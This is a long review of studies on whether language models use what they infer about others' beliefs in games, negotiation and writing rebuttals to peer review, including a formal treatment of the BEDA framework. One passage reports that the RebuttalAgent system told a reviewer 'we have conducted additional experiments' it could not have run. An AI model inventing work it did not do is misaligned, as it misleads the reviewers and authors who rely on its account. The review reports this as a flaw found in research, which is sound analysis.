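The models did badly on both kinds of question, so the small gaps aren't good news. The gaps are also harder to interpret than in SimpleToM, where Mary's ignorance is what the model needs to predict her behaviour. In OpenToM, Amir's feelings about the scarf don't help a model work out how full he thinks the basket is, so a model could get the first right and the second wrong without leaving any belief unused.

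On DynToM, Saxena and colleagues also gave the models a correct table of each person's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in every scene. Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 35.7 to 42.2 per cent and Llama's from 19.7 to 22.0. GPT-oss reached 14.5 per cent, about the accuracy of guessing among seven or eight options. Even when given the correct beliefs, the models failed most of the questions about how those beliefs changed.

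### Predicting Rock and failing to play Paper

These questions are all about someone else's behaviour, whereas *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) examines the model's own. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts an opponent's move will take it into account. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they test only prediction. *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue, with separate retrospective and prospective tasks.

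The main example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move, such as Rock. After a few rounds, a player should see the pattern and keep playing Paper. The models identified the pattern, but many still chose all three moves about equally often.

Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between the rewards *r\** of the best possible player and the rewards *r* of the model, added up over all rounds *t*:

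regret = Σₜ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best player earns 1 per round and a random player averages 0, so a model with a regret of 1 per round does no better than random play. Riemer and colleagues also calculated what the regret would have been if a program had played the winning reply to each of the model's predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
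|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but played almost at random. This may be because the prediction came from a separate prompt, so the model didn't have access to it when choosing a move. Riemer and colleagues therefore added the prediction to the prompt for choosing a move. Mixtral's regret was still 0.643, although following those predictions would have reduced it to 0.119.

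They then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what its opponent was about to play. Its regret was 0.238, much better than random play but nearly three times that of the simple program, which had to discover the pattern. Stressing in the prompt that the model should maximise its reward reduced its regret to 0.153. When they also removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.275, worse than random play. The model had the opponent's move and the payoffs, but it apparently couldn't work out the winning reply without a history of wins and losses to imitate.

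By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, played as well as the simple program but predicted correctly only 63.7 per cent of the time. It would have done much worse by following its predictions. Against an opponent whose moves depended on its own earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.906. Good play and good predictions are therefore poor evidence of each other.

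### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used opponents whose beliefs change from round to round as they learn, because an opponent who always plays Rock hardly has beliefs worth estimating. In each round, both players simultaneously choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider has the opposite payoffs.

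The opponents are programs, so before every round Xie and colleagues can read the probability the opponent assigns to each of the agent's actions and the probability that the opponent will choose each of its own. The simplest opponent learns how often the agent chooses each action, and the more advanced ones model the agent as a learner too. The agent's estimate of what the opponent expects it to do is a second-order belief.

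For example, suppose the agent is the seeker and the two actions are left and right. The opponent is trying to avoid the agent and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent will go left, so it will probably go right. The agent should therefore go right as well. It could fail by misjudging what the opponent expects, or by judging this correctly and going left anyway.

Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six recorded matches and gave GPT-5.4 different versions of the opponent's belief. The model chose the best action in 36 cases (66.7 per cent) when given its own estimate, and in 52 (96.3 per cent) when given the true belief from the simulator. The mean squared error of its forecasts of the opponent's next move also fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

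GPT-5.4 made worse choices with beliefs taken from other matches than with its own estimates. Its moves changed with the belief, so it was using the belief it received. BEDA includes a similar control with random beliefs.

GPT-5.4 had more trouble working out the belief for itself. In a separate test on 24 matches, its reports of what the opponent expected had a mean squared error of 0.027, which is a typical error of about 16 percentage points. Ignoring the history and always answering 50 per cent would have been more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.013, or about 11 points. The constant guess was fairly accurate because these opponents were rarely very sure what the agent would do.

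The histories contained useful information. A predictor that Xie and colleagues trained on other matches forecast the opponents' moves with about a third of GPT-5.4's error, though it had the advantage of training on the same game. GPT-5.4 could also handle the arithmetic. When the researchers gave it the exact rules by which the opponent updates its beliefs, it calculated the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. But it couldn't reliably infer from the moves alone what kind of opponent it faced and what that opponent expected.

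Asking models to reason more explicitly had mixed effects. In live matches of 50 rounds, Xie and colleagues compared models that gave only their move with models that first had to state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply. Against an advanced learner, GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 more points per match as hider when it used this structured output, equivalent to winning four or five more rounds. As seeker it gained 1.7 points, which could be chance. Against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because it uses older runs whose prompts differed.

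The fields that the models filled in show where their reasoning failed. In another set of matches, Qwen2.5-7B always played the move it had named as best, but it often failed to work out that move from its own prediction. A seeker should always choose the move it predicts the opponent will make, yet when Qwen2.5-7B was the seeker, its "best" move matched its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds. In a small test, GPT-5.4 chose the move that followed from its own prediction in all 54 cases, though its predictions were often poor.

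Training can produce the second pattern in a small model too. After one run of reinforcement learning, more than 99 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's moves followed from its stated forecasts. But the forecasts were worse than always forecasting 50 per cent, and the model lost 4.4 points per match on average.

### How far the newer evidence moves the fault

In newer studies, more of the failure comes from inferring beliefs and less from using them. In 2024, Riemer and colleagues found that a large open model lost rounds it should have won even when it was told its opponent's next move. In 2026, GPT-5.4 nearly always chose well once it had the right belief, and its main weakness was inferring that belief from the history. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) reports a similar result for agents choosing between sources. Given the correct beliefs, five of the models chose correctly in all 218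 cases and a sixth in 216.

Part of this change comes from the tests, since each makes a different step hard. It is easy to infer that Mary doesn't know about the mould, so nearly all the errors in SimpleToM occur when the model has to apply that fact. In hide-and-seek, the opponent's expectations are hard to infer, but once they are known, the model only has to choose between two actions using a simple rule. Xie and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 could have used the supplied belief by following a rule about direction. In a negotiation, inferring the other side's beliefs and acting on them are both hard.

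Large gaps between belief accuracy and task success remain in more complicated settings. *EnactToM* (2026) tests agents that must coordinate in a simulated environment. On its hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7 per cent of the tasks. For o3, the figures were 52.5 and 5.0 per cent. None of the seven frontier models succeeded on all three attempts at any hard task, which is the test's standard for reliability. An agent can also fail these tasks because it plans badly or wastes moves, so not all of the difference can be attributed to unused beliefs.

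### Three explanations for what remains

A model with a correct belief might fail to act on it for any of three reasons. It may be unable to work out the right action from the belief. It may be able to do so, but only when something in the prompt triggers that reasoning. Or it may represent the belief internally, but in a way that has no connection to how it chooses an action.

The best evidence that a model lacks an ability is that it fails even when given the right information. The small models given correct tables on DynToM still failed, as did Llama-3 when it knew the opponent's move but had no record of earlier rounds. These failures don't prove that the ability is absent, because a different prompt might bring it out, but they do show that supplying a belief isn't always enough.

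Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a character's behaviour almost perfectly once it was reminded of its own answer about what the character knew, which supports the view that models have an ability they don't use unprompted. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) found the same thing earlier with a test in which the model chooses its own action. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to use the suit soon. On items like this, GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time when asked where a character like Owen would look for the object, but 50 per cent of the time when asked whom it should help by giving information. Guessing would score 26 per cent on the second question, and people scored 90 per cent.

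Zhou and colleagues then added hints. Stating where Owen would look helped a great deal, but so did stating only that the useful information was about an item's location. The second hint indicated what kind of inference to make without giving anyone's belief, and GPT-4 could evidently make the inference with that guidance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the relevant inference among all those the model could make.

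To show that a correct belief goes unused, a study must show that the model holds the belief when it chooses and that the belief does not affect the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for this in a simple grid world, using the internal activations of gpt-oss-20b. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved in that direction. A statistical model based on beliefs read from the activations predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's actions before the agent had reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards, so the connection between belief and action may strengthen as the agent reasons. However, these are beliefs about walls rather than strategic dialogue, and three cases do not show how often such failures occur.

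*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a similar gap between belief and action in vision-language models. In one trial, an agent's final movement did not match its stated belief because it failed to turn its spatial description into movement in the right direction. An agent that only has to write a message doesn't face that particular problem.

A reminder could raise a model's score whether the model needed a prompt to use a belief or lacked a connection between that belief and its choice of action, so the higher score doesn't show which was the problem. When the harness adds "Mary is not aware of the mould" above the question, it may prompt the model to think about Mary. It may also turn an isolated internal representation into text, which the model can use well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the internal representation of the belief without changing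 the text, and see whether the action changed. In negotiation, the present evidence most likely means that capable models often don't think of the relevant belief unless prompted. There is little evidence for a missing connection, and a lack of ability fits older and smaller models better than newer ones.

### From predicting Mary to choosing one's own words

A model that predicts what Mary will do in the supermarket has no goal of its own there, so it needs to consider only her knowledge and habits. A negotiating agent has to combine the counterpart's preferences with its own and with some idea of how the counterpart will react. The neighbour in the camping game might correctly predict that the runner will reject any deal without water, and still open by asking for two packages of water, because it never connected that prediction with its own low ranking for water.

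The number of options matters too. Mary can only pay or report the mould, and the seeker can only go left or right, but the neighbour can ask, offer, plead, concede or mislead, about any combination of packages and in any wording. A correct belief about the runner rules out some of these messages as pointless but doesn't determine which is best. Saxena and colleagues note that all their tests are multiple choice and that the gap may be different in free writing.

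The test in Lombardi and Lenci's *Doing Things with Words* (2025) is closer to conversation, though it is still multiple choice. In one scene, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking literally whether the window can still be opened. The right response to the same question therefore depends on a second-order belief. Across 200 such simulations, GPT-4o-mini often chose responses that didn't fit what the characters believed, even though some versions stated the second-order beliefs outright.

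A model that can use a belief in a single decision may not keep using it through a conversation, which requires many decisions in a row. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, a model with 9 billion parameters chose correctly in 216 of 218 single decisions, but it completed just 2 of 40 whole tasks without the correct beliefs and 1 of 40 with them. A model with 27 billion parameters did benefit from the correct beliefs, completing 30 tasks with them and 22 without.

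## Writing the belief into the prompt

The simplest way to make a language agent use a belief estimate is to write the estimate into its prompt. The harness prompts a model to estimate what the counterpart wants or believes, then pastes the answer above the request for the next message. Reminding a model that Mary doesn't know about the mould is a minimal example. In a negotiation, the harness has to repeat this every turn, because each new message can change the estimate.

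### MindDial's two beliefs

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built MindDial, an early system of this kind, and tested it on two games in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*. One is the camping negotiation. The other is Mutual Friends, a cooperative game in which each player has a private list of friends with attributes such as name, hobby and school. The players must talk to find the only friend who is on both lists.

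MindDial tracks two beliefs about the solution to the game. In Mutual Friends, the first-order belief is the speaker's current idea of who the shared friend is. The second-order belief is the speaker's idea of whom the other player has in mind. Suppose Alice thinks the friend is Joe Smith, and Bob asks about Joe Davis. The two beliefs differ only in the surname, so Alice answers "No, Smith" without repeating the first name.

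After each message from the other player, the harness makes a series of requests to the model:

1. Name the friend you believe is the mutual one, and write "unknown" for any attribute you aren't sure of.
2. Name the friend you think the other player believes it is, in the same format.
3. Given both answers, write a message that brings the two estimates together and settles the unknown attributes.
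4. Say whether you have found the friend.

In the camping game, the model instead states how it will divide the packages and predicts how the other camper will divide them, without ranking the items in either answer. The harness then prompts the model for a message that aligns the two expected deals. The "second-order" label is also loose here, because the other camper's intended division is a plan rather than a belief about a belief.

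Alignment is a sensible goal in Mutual Friends, where both players win by settling on the same friend. In a negotiation, the instruction to align does not specify who should concede. Say the neighbour expects to get three firewood and two food packages, but thinks the runner expects to keep two of the food packages. The neighbour could follow the instruction either by giving up a food package, losing 5 points, or by persuading the runner to give one up.

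### What MindDial gained

Qiu and colleagues used four models to write the messages. They trained two small versions of Llama 2 on human dialogues, then again on 3 per cent of those dialogues with belief estimates added, which is about 27 dialogues for the camping game. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without training them. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the table compares the results without belief estimates and with both.

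| Model | Friend found | Camping deal agreed | Deal Pareto optimal | Joint points per agreed deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (trained) | 24.7% → 28.3% | 24% → 62% | 12% → 26% | 32.8 → 35.3 |
| Llama 2 13B (trained) | 36.3% → 44.7% | 70% → 92% | 24% → 40% | 35.8 → 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 10.7% → 24.3% | 80% → 86% | 18% → 26% | 34.0 → 35.8 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 75.0% → 76.0% | 94% → 96% | 8% → 20% | 35.3 → 36.0 |

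Every figure improved, but GPT-4 barely improved on Mutual Friends, and its success rate there fell to 69.7 per cent with only the second-order belief. Its best result was still well below the 96 per cent that a small network built for the game reached in 2017.

In the camping game, much of the benefit came from closing more deals, since a failed negotiation leaves each player with only 5 points. The deals themselves improved less. If all rankings are equally common, handing out all nine packages regardless of preferences gives an average joint score of 36, and the best possible deals average 40. GPT-4 averaged 36.0 with belief estimates. It tended to split items evenly, sometimes giving each camper one package of an item and leaving the third unclaimed. Its share of Pareto optimal deals rose from 8 to 20 per cent, but all the percentages for this game are even numbers, which suggests 50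 games per setting, so the rise would be from four games to ten.

The method also depends on which model makes the estimates. In Mutual Friends, GPT-4's second-order estimates had a precision of 76 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the larger Llama model and 30 per cent for the smaller one. When the larger Llama model received estimates from either Llama model, itself included, it found the friend less often than with no estimates. Its gains in the table must therefore have relied on estimates from a GPT model.

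Qiu and colleagues also had 16 students play against GPT-3.5. The version with belief estimates did better in both games, but the samples were tiny. Its success rate in Mutual Friends was 62.5 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the version without them, which is consistent with five successes in eight games and four in seven.

### Adding a strategy

MindDial's model has to decide what to do about a belief while it writes the message. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) separates the decision from the writing. Its system, RebuttalAgent, writes rebuttals, the replies that researchers send to the reviewers of a paper they have submitted. The researchers don't know the reviewers' backgrounds or biases, and have little space to persuade them.

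The system splits a review into separate criticisms and finds the passages of the paper most relevant to each. It then writes a profile of the reviewer, covering their likely verdict, attitude, main concern and expertise. A profile might describe a sceptical domain expert who will probably reject the paper and is mainly worried about the experiments. The system also classifies each criticism by type and severity. The model uses the profile and classification to write a strategy, which is a numbered list of steps for answering the criticism, and then writes the reply.

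He and colleagues scored the replies from 0 to 10 with a judge model that they had trained on more than 100,000 examples. Its ratings matched people's more closely than GPT-4.1's did. The main test used 6,000 criticisms from real reviews, but it didn't measure whether any reviewer would have changed their verdict.

| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked for a reply | 8.50 |
| GPT-4.1, analysis and plan first | 8.37 |
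| GPT-4.1, full pipeline | 8.76 |
| o3, asked for a reply | 9.21 |
| o3, full pipeline | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for a reply | 7.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on example replies | 8.27 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | 8.79 |
| Qwen3-8B, both kinds of training (RebuttalAgent) | 9.42 |

Prompting accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The full pipeline added 0.26 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for o3, while the two kinds of training together added 1.46 for Qwen3-8B, though a weaker model has more room to improve. A simpler prompt, in which GPT-4.1 analysed the comments and planned before replying, lowered its score. Even the full pipeline's gain is doubtful, because GPT-4.1's average persuasiveness across the four types of criticism was 7.88 both with and without it. Its clarity and constructiveness hardly changed either.

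In another test, He and colleagues gave the trained agent's profiles and strategies to untrained models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.10 with the profile, 7.80 with the strategy and 7.76 with both. Qwen3-8B scored 7.70, 7.88 and 7.90, respectively. Once a model had the strategy, the profile added almost nothing. The total benefit is harder to judge because Qwen3-8B with neither scored 7.31 in this test but 7.96 in the main comparison, which is higher than any of its scores with the profile, the strategy or both.

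The ranking of the systems also depends on the judge. Three experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 criticisms, giving RebuttalAgent an average of 9.57 and o3 an average of 9.26. When GPT-5 was the judge, o3 scored 8.64 without using the pipeline, and RebuttalAgent scored 7.83.

One of the printed examples shows a more serious problem. A reviewer asks how a paper defines part of its method and whether the choice affects performance. RebuttalAgent replies that "we have conducted additional experiments" and describes the results. The agent can't run experiments, so it made these up unless the paper's authors happened to have run them. He and colleagues had tried to prevent such inventions by leaving criticisms that call for new experiments out of the training data. The agent may have judged correctly what the reviewer wanted, but that estimate doesn't limit what it claims.

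### The case for simply stating the belief

Developers can write a belief into the prompt without a list of possible rankings, labelled examples or access to the model's weights. The same few lines of code can work for both a salary negotiation and a sales call. People can read the estimate and see where it went wrong, and developers who switch to a better model get better estimates without building anything new.

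Writing beliefs into the prompt can also help without any training. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, asked models to describe both speakers' mental states before each message. They tested this on Sotopia, a set of role-played scenes in which each speaker has a private goal, such as one where two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. On the hardest scenes, GPT-5-nano's score for achieving goals rose from 6.24 to 6.67 out of 10, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 5.26 to 5.86. On the full set, Qwen's score barely changed (7.26 to 7.30). Both speakers used the same method and their scores were averaged, so the gains show that pairs of agents did better together, but not that an agent with belief estimates would do better against one without them.

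Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested newer models as buyers. Their prompt tells the buyer to keep estimating the seller's cost and supplies a formula for what a deal is worth. One part of the formula is the buyer's share of the possible gain:

share = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

Suppose the buyer has a budget of $500 and could close at $450. If the seller's cost is $400, the buyer would get half of the possible gain. If the cost is $350, the same price would give the buyer only a third, so the buyer has more reason to keep bargaining. The model can use the formula to work out how a change in its belief about the cost affects the buyer's share.

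With this prompt, scores for buying a single product rose from 1.85 to 2.03 out of 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 1.46 to 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower scores came from a prompt with only an instruction to reason before acting. Some of the gain probably came from seeing the formula, because Oh and colleagues used the same formula to score the deals. They also told buyers to assume the lowest realistic cost, so the estimate is partly a bargaining target. However, they report that GPT-4o also improved substantially when it was given no formula and told only to consider the seller's hidden cost, flexibility and likely reaction.

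A stated belief doesn't always help the agent that has it. Cosentino and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, playing a car seller, a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the buyer's average rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's, if anything, fell (0.45 to 0.40). Requiring both sides to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found that explicit theory-of-mind reasoning helped a 4-billion-parameter model only when they trained it to do it. Stronger models may not need such training. GPT-5.4 managed without it in hide-and-seek when given the true beliefs, though it had only two moves to choose from.

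### What the prompt leaves undecided

Suppose the harness gives the neighbour in the camping game this prompt:

> You are dividing nine packages with a runner. You want food most, then firewood, then water. You are 54 per cent confident that the runner wants water most. You also estimate that the runner thinks you want firewood most, doesn't know that water is last on your list, and would like to finish soon. The runner has just asked for extra water. Write your next message.

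Even if every estimate is correct, the model still has to work out which ones matter now. The runner's ranking bears directly on what to offer. The wish to finish soon matters only if the neighbour is thinking of holding out, and the mistake about firewood matters only if the neighbour means to use or correct that mistake. In the BEDA paper, Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for often passing on all the available beliefs with no principle for choosing what to reveal. They use MindDial as one of their baselines.

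The model must also decide how to use a belief that matters. It could offer all the water in return for food and firewood, and let the runner think this is a sacrifice. It could correct the runner's view of its priorities by admitting that it values water least, which might earn some trust but would weaken its position. Or it could say that the runner seems to want water most, and give the runner a chance to disagree. All three messages fit the prompt, so the choice depends on the habits the model acquired in training. Hua and colleagues warn that a friendly, helpful model may volunteer its user's private information and give in as soon as it meets resistance.

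An offer of three water and one food suits a runner who ranks water first much better than one who shares the neighbour's ranking. The neighbour should probably make the offer if it is 95 per cent confident in its estimate of the runner's ranking, but at 54 per cent it might do better to ask a question first. The prompt gives no threshold for deciding between the two. The stated confidence may also be a poor guide to whether the estimate is right. In *Mind or Message?*, Li and colleagues found that it was almost the same for right and wrong estimates.

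Some systems ask the model to record its uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which plays text-based games, requires a belief summary that states how confident the agent is about each item and contains no plans. Excluding plans keeps intentions out of the estimate, but the agent still needs a way to decide how to act on an uncertain belief. In RebuttalAgent, the prompt for profiling reviewers asks for a confidence score from 1 to 10, but the trained agent's output format has no place for one.

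A developer can add rules to the prompt, such as "never reveal your own ranking" or "ask a question if you are less than 70 per cent sure". But someone has to work out the right rules for each task, and the model may not follow them.

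## Beliefs as constraints on what may be said

A neighbour who is only 54 per cent sure of the runner's ranking needs a rule for when to rely on that estimate. BEDA (Belief Estimation for Dialogue Acts) provides one. MindDial put all its estimates into the prompt, whereas BEDA is meant to compare each estimate with a threshold first and pass on only the facts that suit the kind of move the agent is making. Li and colleagues released the framework in December 2025 and published an extended abstract at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems.

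### States, events and knowledge

BEDA's definitions come from a game theory textbook by Bonanno (2015). A state is a complete description of the relevant facts. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true.

Take the game that Li and colleagues use to test deception. A valuable object is in one of two containers, and a burglar talks to the keeper of the house before opening one of them. The keeper tries to talk the burglar into opening the wrong one. Suppose the object is a watch, the containers are a tin and a can, and the only other relevant fact is whether the burglar has already looked inside them. There are then four states:

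| State | Where the watch is | Has the burglar looked? |
|---|---|---|
| a | Tin | Yes |
| b | Tin | No |
| c | Can | Yes |
| d | Can | No |

"The watch is in the tin" is the event E = {a, b}.

An information partition groups together the states a player can't tell apart. The keeper, who hid the watch, knows where it is but not whether the burglar has looked, so the keeper's groups are {a, b} and {c, d}. A burglar who has looked knows the exact state, and one who hasn't can't tell b from d, so the burglar's groups are {a}, {c} and {b, d}.

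Write I(x) for the group that contains state x. A player knows E in state x if the whole of I(x) lies inside E, which means that E is true in every state the player still considers possible. The knowledge operator K turns an event into the event that a player knows it:

KE = {x : I(x) ⊆ E}

For the burglar, K_B E = {a}. In state b the watch is also in the tin, but the burglar can't rule out d. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬K_B E = {b, c, d} contains the states in which the burglar doesn't know that the watch is in the tin. This differs from K_B ¬E = {c}, which contains only the state in which the burglar knows that it isn't there. In b and d the burglar doesn't know whether the watch is in the tin.

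Since K_B E is itself an event, the keeper can be unsure about it. When the watch is in the tin, the keeper can't tell a from b, and so can't know whether the burglar knows. Probabilities can express this uncertainty, with the probability of an event being the sum of the probabilities of its states. Let A stand for the keeper, who is speaking, and suppose the keeper assigns probability 0.3 to state a and 0.7 to state b. Then P_A(E) = 1, because the keeper is certain where the watch is, and P_A(K_B E) = 0.3, which is a second-order belief.

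### Two kinds of permitted statement

BEDA defines two dialogue acts by what the speaker believes before speaking. Both allow for a small error, ε. Telling the listener E is an adversarial act if

P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(¬K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε

and an alignment act if

P_A(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_A(K_B E) ≥ 1 − ε

Adversarial and alignment acts (the latter unrelated to AI alignment) both require the speaker to be confident that E is true. An adversarial act also requires confidence that the listener doesn't know E, while an alignment act requires confidence that the listener does. Since the listener either knows E or doesn't, P_A(¬K_B E) = 1 − P_A(K_B E), so the speaker's estimates of whether E is true and whether the listener knows it are enough to classify any statement.

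Suppose, for illustration, that ε = 0.1. The speaker must then be at least 90 per cent sure that a statement is true. The probability that the listener knows it must be at most 10 per cent for the adversarial act and at least 90 per cent for the alignment act.

| Statement | P_A(E) | P_A(K_B E) | Permitted act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watch is in the tin. | 0.99 | 0.05 | Adversarial |
| The keeper may lie to the burglar. | 0.97 | 0.96 | Alignment |
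| The keeper opened the tin nine hours ago. | 0.95 | 0.50 | Neither |
| The burglar's friend opened the can seven hours ago. | 0.40 | 0.02 | Neither |

The keeper is sure of having opened the tin but does not know whether the burglar knows this, so that statement counts as neither act. The statement about the friend would probably be new to the burglar, but the keeper doubts it is true.

Which statements qualify depends heavily on ε. At 0.02 none of the four would qualify, and at 0.5 the one about opening the tin would qualify for either act. Li and colleagues use the same ε for every language model they test but don't report its value.

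### From the constraint to a sentence

The constraints narrow the list of facts but don't pick one or put it into words. To do both, Li and colleagues write π_A(u, E | C) for the probability that the speaker conveys fact E with utterance u in context C, which covers the conversation and the task. This splits into two factors:

π_A(u, E | C) = π_A(u | E, C) · π_A(E | C)

A language model supplies π_A(u | E, C), the probability of a sentence once the fact is chosen. The other factor, π_A(E | C), is the probability of choosing that fact. To avoid adding human assumptions beyond the constraints, Li and colleagues apply the principle of maximum entropy, which means using the most evenly spread distribution that fits what is known. If *m* facts satisfy the constraints, each gets a probability of 1/*m*, and all other facts get zero.

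As 1/*m* is the same for every permitted fact, it can't affect which combination of fact and sentence has the highest probability. It therefore drops out, which leaves this problem:

maximise π_A(u | E, C) over all u and E
subject to P_A(E | C) ≥ 1 − ε
and either P_A(¬K_B E | C) ≥ 1 − ε (adversarial) or P_A(K_B E | C) ≥ 1 − ε (alignment)

If the formula gives every permitted fact the same prior probability, what the agent says depends on how easy each fact is to phrase. Suppose the constraints permit two facts, and the most probable sentence has a probability of 0.05 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Equal priors halve both numbers, so the speaker still states the first fact. But a sentence can be probable merely because it is short or because there is only one obvious way to phrase the fact. "The watch is in the tin" would probably be more probable than a subtle remark about who opened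 what and when.

### How BEDA runs

The working system consists of a world set, a belief estimator and a language model that writes the messages. In the theory, the speaker can choose any event, and even four states allow 16 events. In practice, the designers write the world set for each game as a fixed list of statements.

| Game | Statements in the world set | What BEDA selects | Estimator accuracy |
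|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper and burglar | Background facts, such as who opened which container | Facts the keeper has and the burglar seems to lack | 89.0% |
| Mutual Friends | The other player suspects that the friend has a certain hobby, school or other attribute | What the other player seems to suspect | 90.1% |
| Camping | A camper's ranking is, or isn't, a particular one of the six | The other camper's ranking, and a fact about the agent's own ranking that the other camper seems not to know | 74.4% |

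The estimator uses BERT, a small language model from 2018 that turns text into vectors of numbers instead of writing replies. In the burglar game, BERT produces a vector for each message. Another layer combines these with a vector for each statement in the world set, and a small classifier predicts whether the burglar knows that statement. According to the full paper, Li and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the added parts, but the extended abstract describes BERT itself as fine-tuned.

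Two GPT-3.5 agents played 1,000 games of Mutual Friends to produce training data. After each message, Li and colleagues asked the players what they believed about the mutual friend and used the answers as the correct labels. They made an equal number of wrong examples by changing an attribute or a value, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The estimator scored 90.1 per cent, which measures only how well it predicts GPT-3.5's own reports of its beliefs.

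The camping figure is the average share of pairwise comparisons that the estimator got right, not the share of whole rankings. A ranking of three items contains three comparisons: food against water, food against firewood, and water against firewood. If the runner ranks water first, then food, then firewood, an estimate that swaps food and firewood gets two of the three right and scores 67 per cent. Random guesses would average 50 per cent. With an average of 74.4 per cent, anywhere from 23 to 74 per cent of the rankings could be entirely correct, depending on how many comparisons the other rankings get wrong.

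Small errors also add up when an agent relies on several estimates. If the estimator is right about each statement 89 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five statements in a row right only 56 per cent of the time.

The implementation is looser than the theory in other ways. In the burglar game, BEDA treats every fact on the keeper's list as certain, so it estimates only what the burglar knows. It then selects the facts that the estimator labels "unknown". If this label means that "unknown" is more probable than "known", ε is in effect 0.5. In the camping game, a classifier picks the most probable of the six rankings, however low its probability. A neighbour who is 54 per cent sure that the runner ranks water first would still receive that ranking as a fact, although the theory would rule it out with ε = 0.1.

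The language model's weights stay frozen. The model receives the selected facts as text and writes the next message at temperature 0, so it picks the most probable word at each step. The formula requires trying each permitted fact in turn and comparing the best sentences, but the harness doesn't do this. In one printed example, it gives the model five facts at once.

In the camping game, the prompt contains the agent's actual ranking, its neighbour's ranking and what the neighbour thinks the agent's ranking is, followed by a request for the next message. It doesn't name either act or include instructions for using the rankings. At this stage BEDA looks much like MindDial, except that a trained classifier makes the estimates and a selection rule determines which ones the model sees.

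### A constraint without a payoff

Of the four statements in the table, only "the watch is in the tin" qualifies for the adversarial act. It is true, the keeper is sure of it, and the burglar almost certainly doesn't know it, but it is also the one thing the keeper must not say. The printed example with five facts includes the same kind of statement, since the first fact on the keeper's list of things to draw on is the true location of a painting.

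This can happen because the formula has terms for truth, the listener's knowledge and the probability of the wording, but none for the payoff, which depends on whether the keeper still has the watch. An agent that predicted the burglar's reply to each statement would reject this one. The language model might reject it too, because its context includes the task, from which it could infer that giving away the location would be foolish. But the strategy would then come from the model's learned tendencies, as it did when the estimates were simply part of the prompt.

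The camping game has the same problem. Suppose the runner wrongly thinks that the neighbour ranks firewood first, then food, then water. The world set contains the statement that this isn't the neighbour's ranking. The statement is true and the runner doesn't know it, so telling the runner is an adversarial act. But it would also correct a mistake that helps the neighbour, who can use the mistake to present a request for food as a compromise.

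The formula also doesn't favour a useful alignment act over an empty one. "The watch is in the tin or the can" is true in all four states, and everyone knows it, so it always qualifies. A sensible world set would leave it out, but then the designers would have to judge what is worth saying, which the equal probabilities were supposed to avoid.

The definitions also cover only statements that can be true or false, which excludes questions and offers, such as an offer of three water and one food. The polite message considered at the start opened with a good alignment act, the remark that water mattered most to the runner's group, and then made a poor offer. BEDA's constraint would apply to the remark but not to the offer.

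### Fooled or merely ignorant

Li and colleagues use the word "belief" for what Bonanno calls knowledge. Bonanno notes that KE is always a subset of E, because every state belongs to its own group. If the whole group lies inside E, so does the actual state, and E is true. The difference between belief and knowledge matters for deception because a player in this model can be ignorant but can't know something false.

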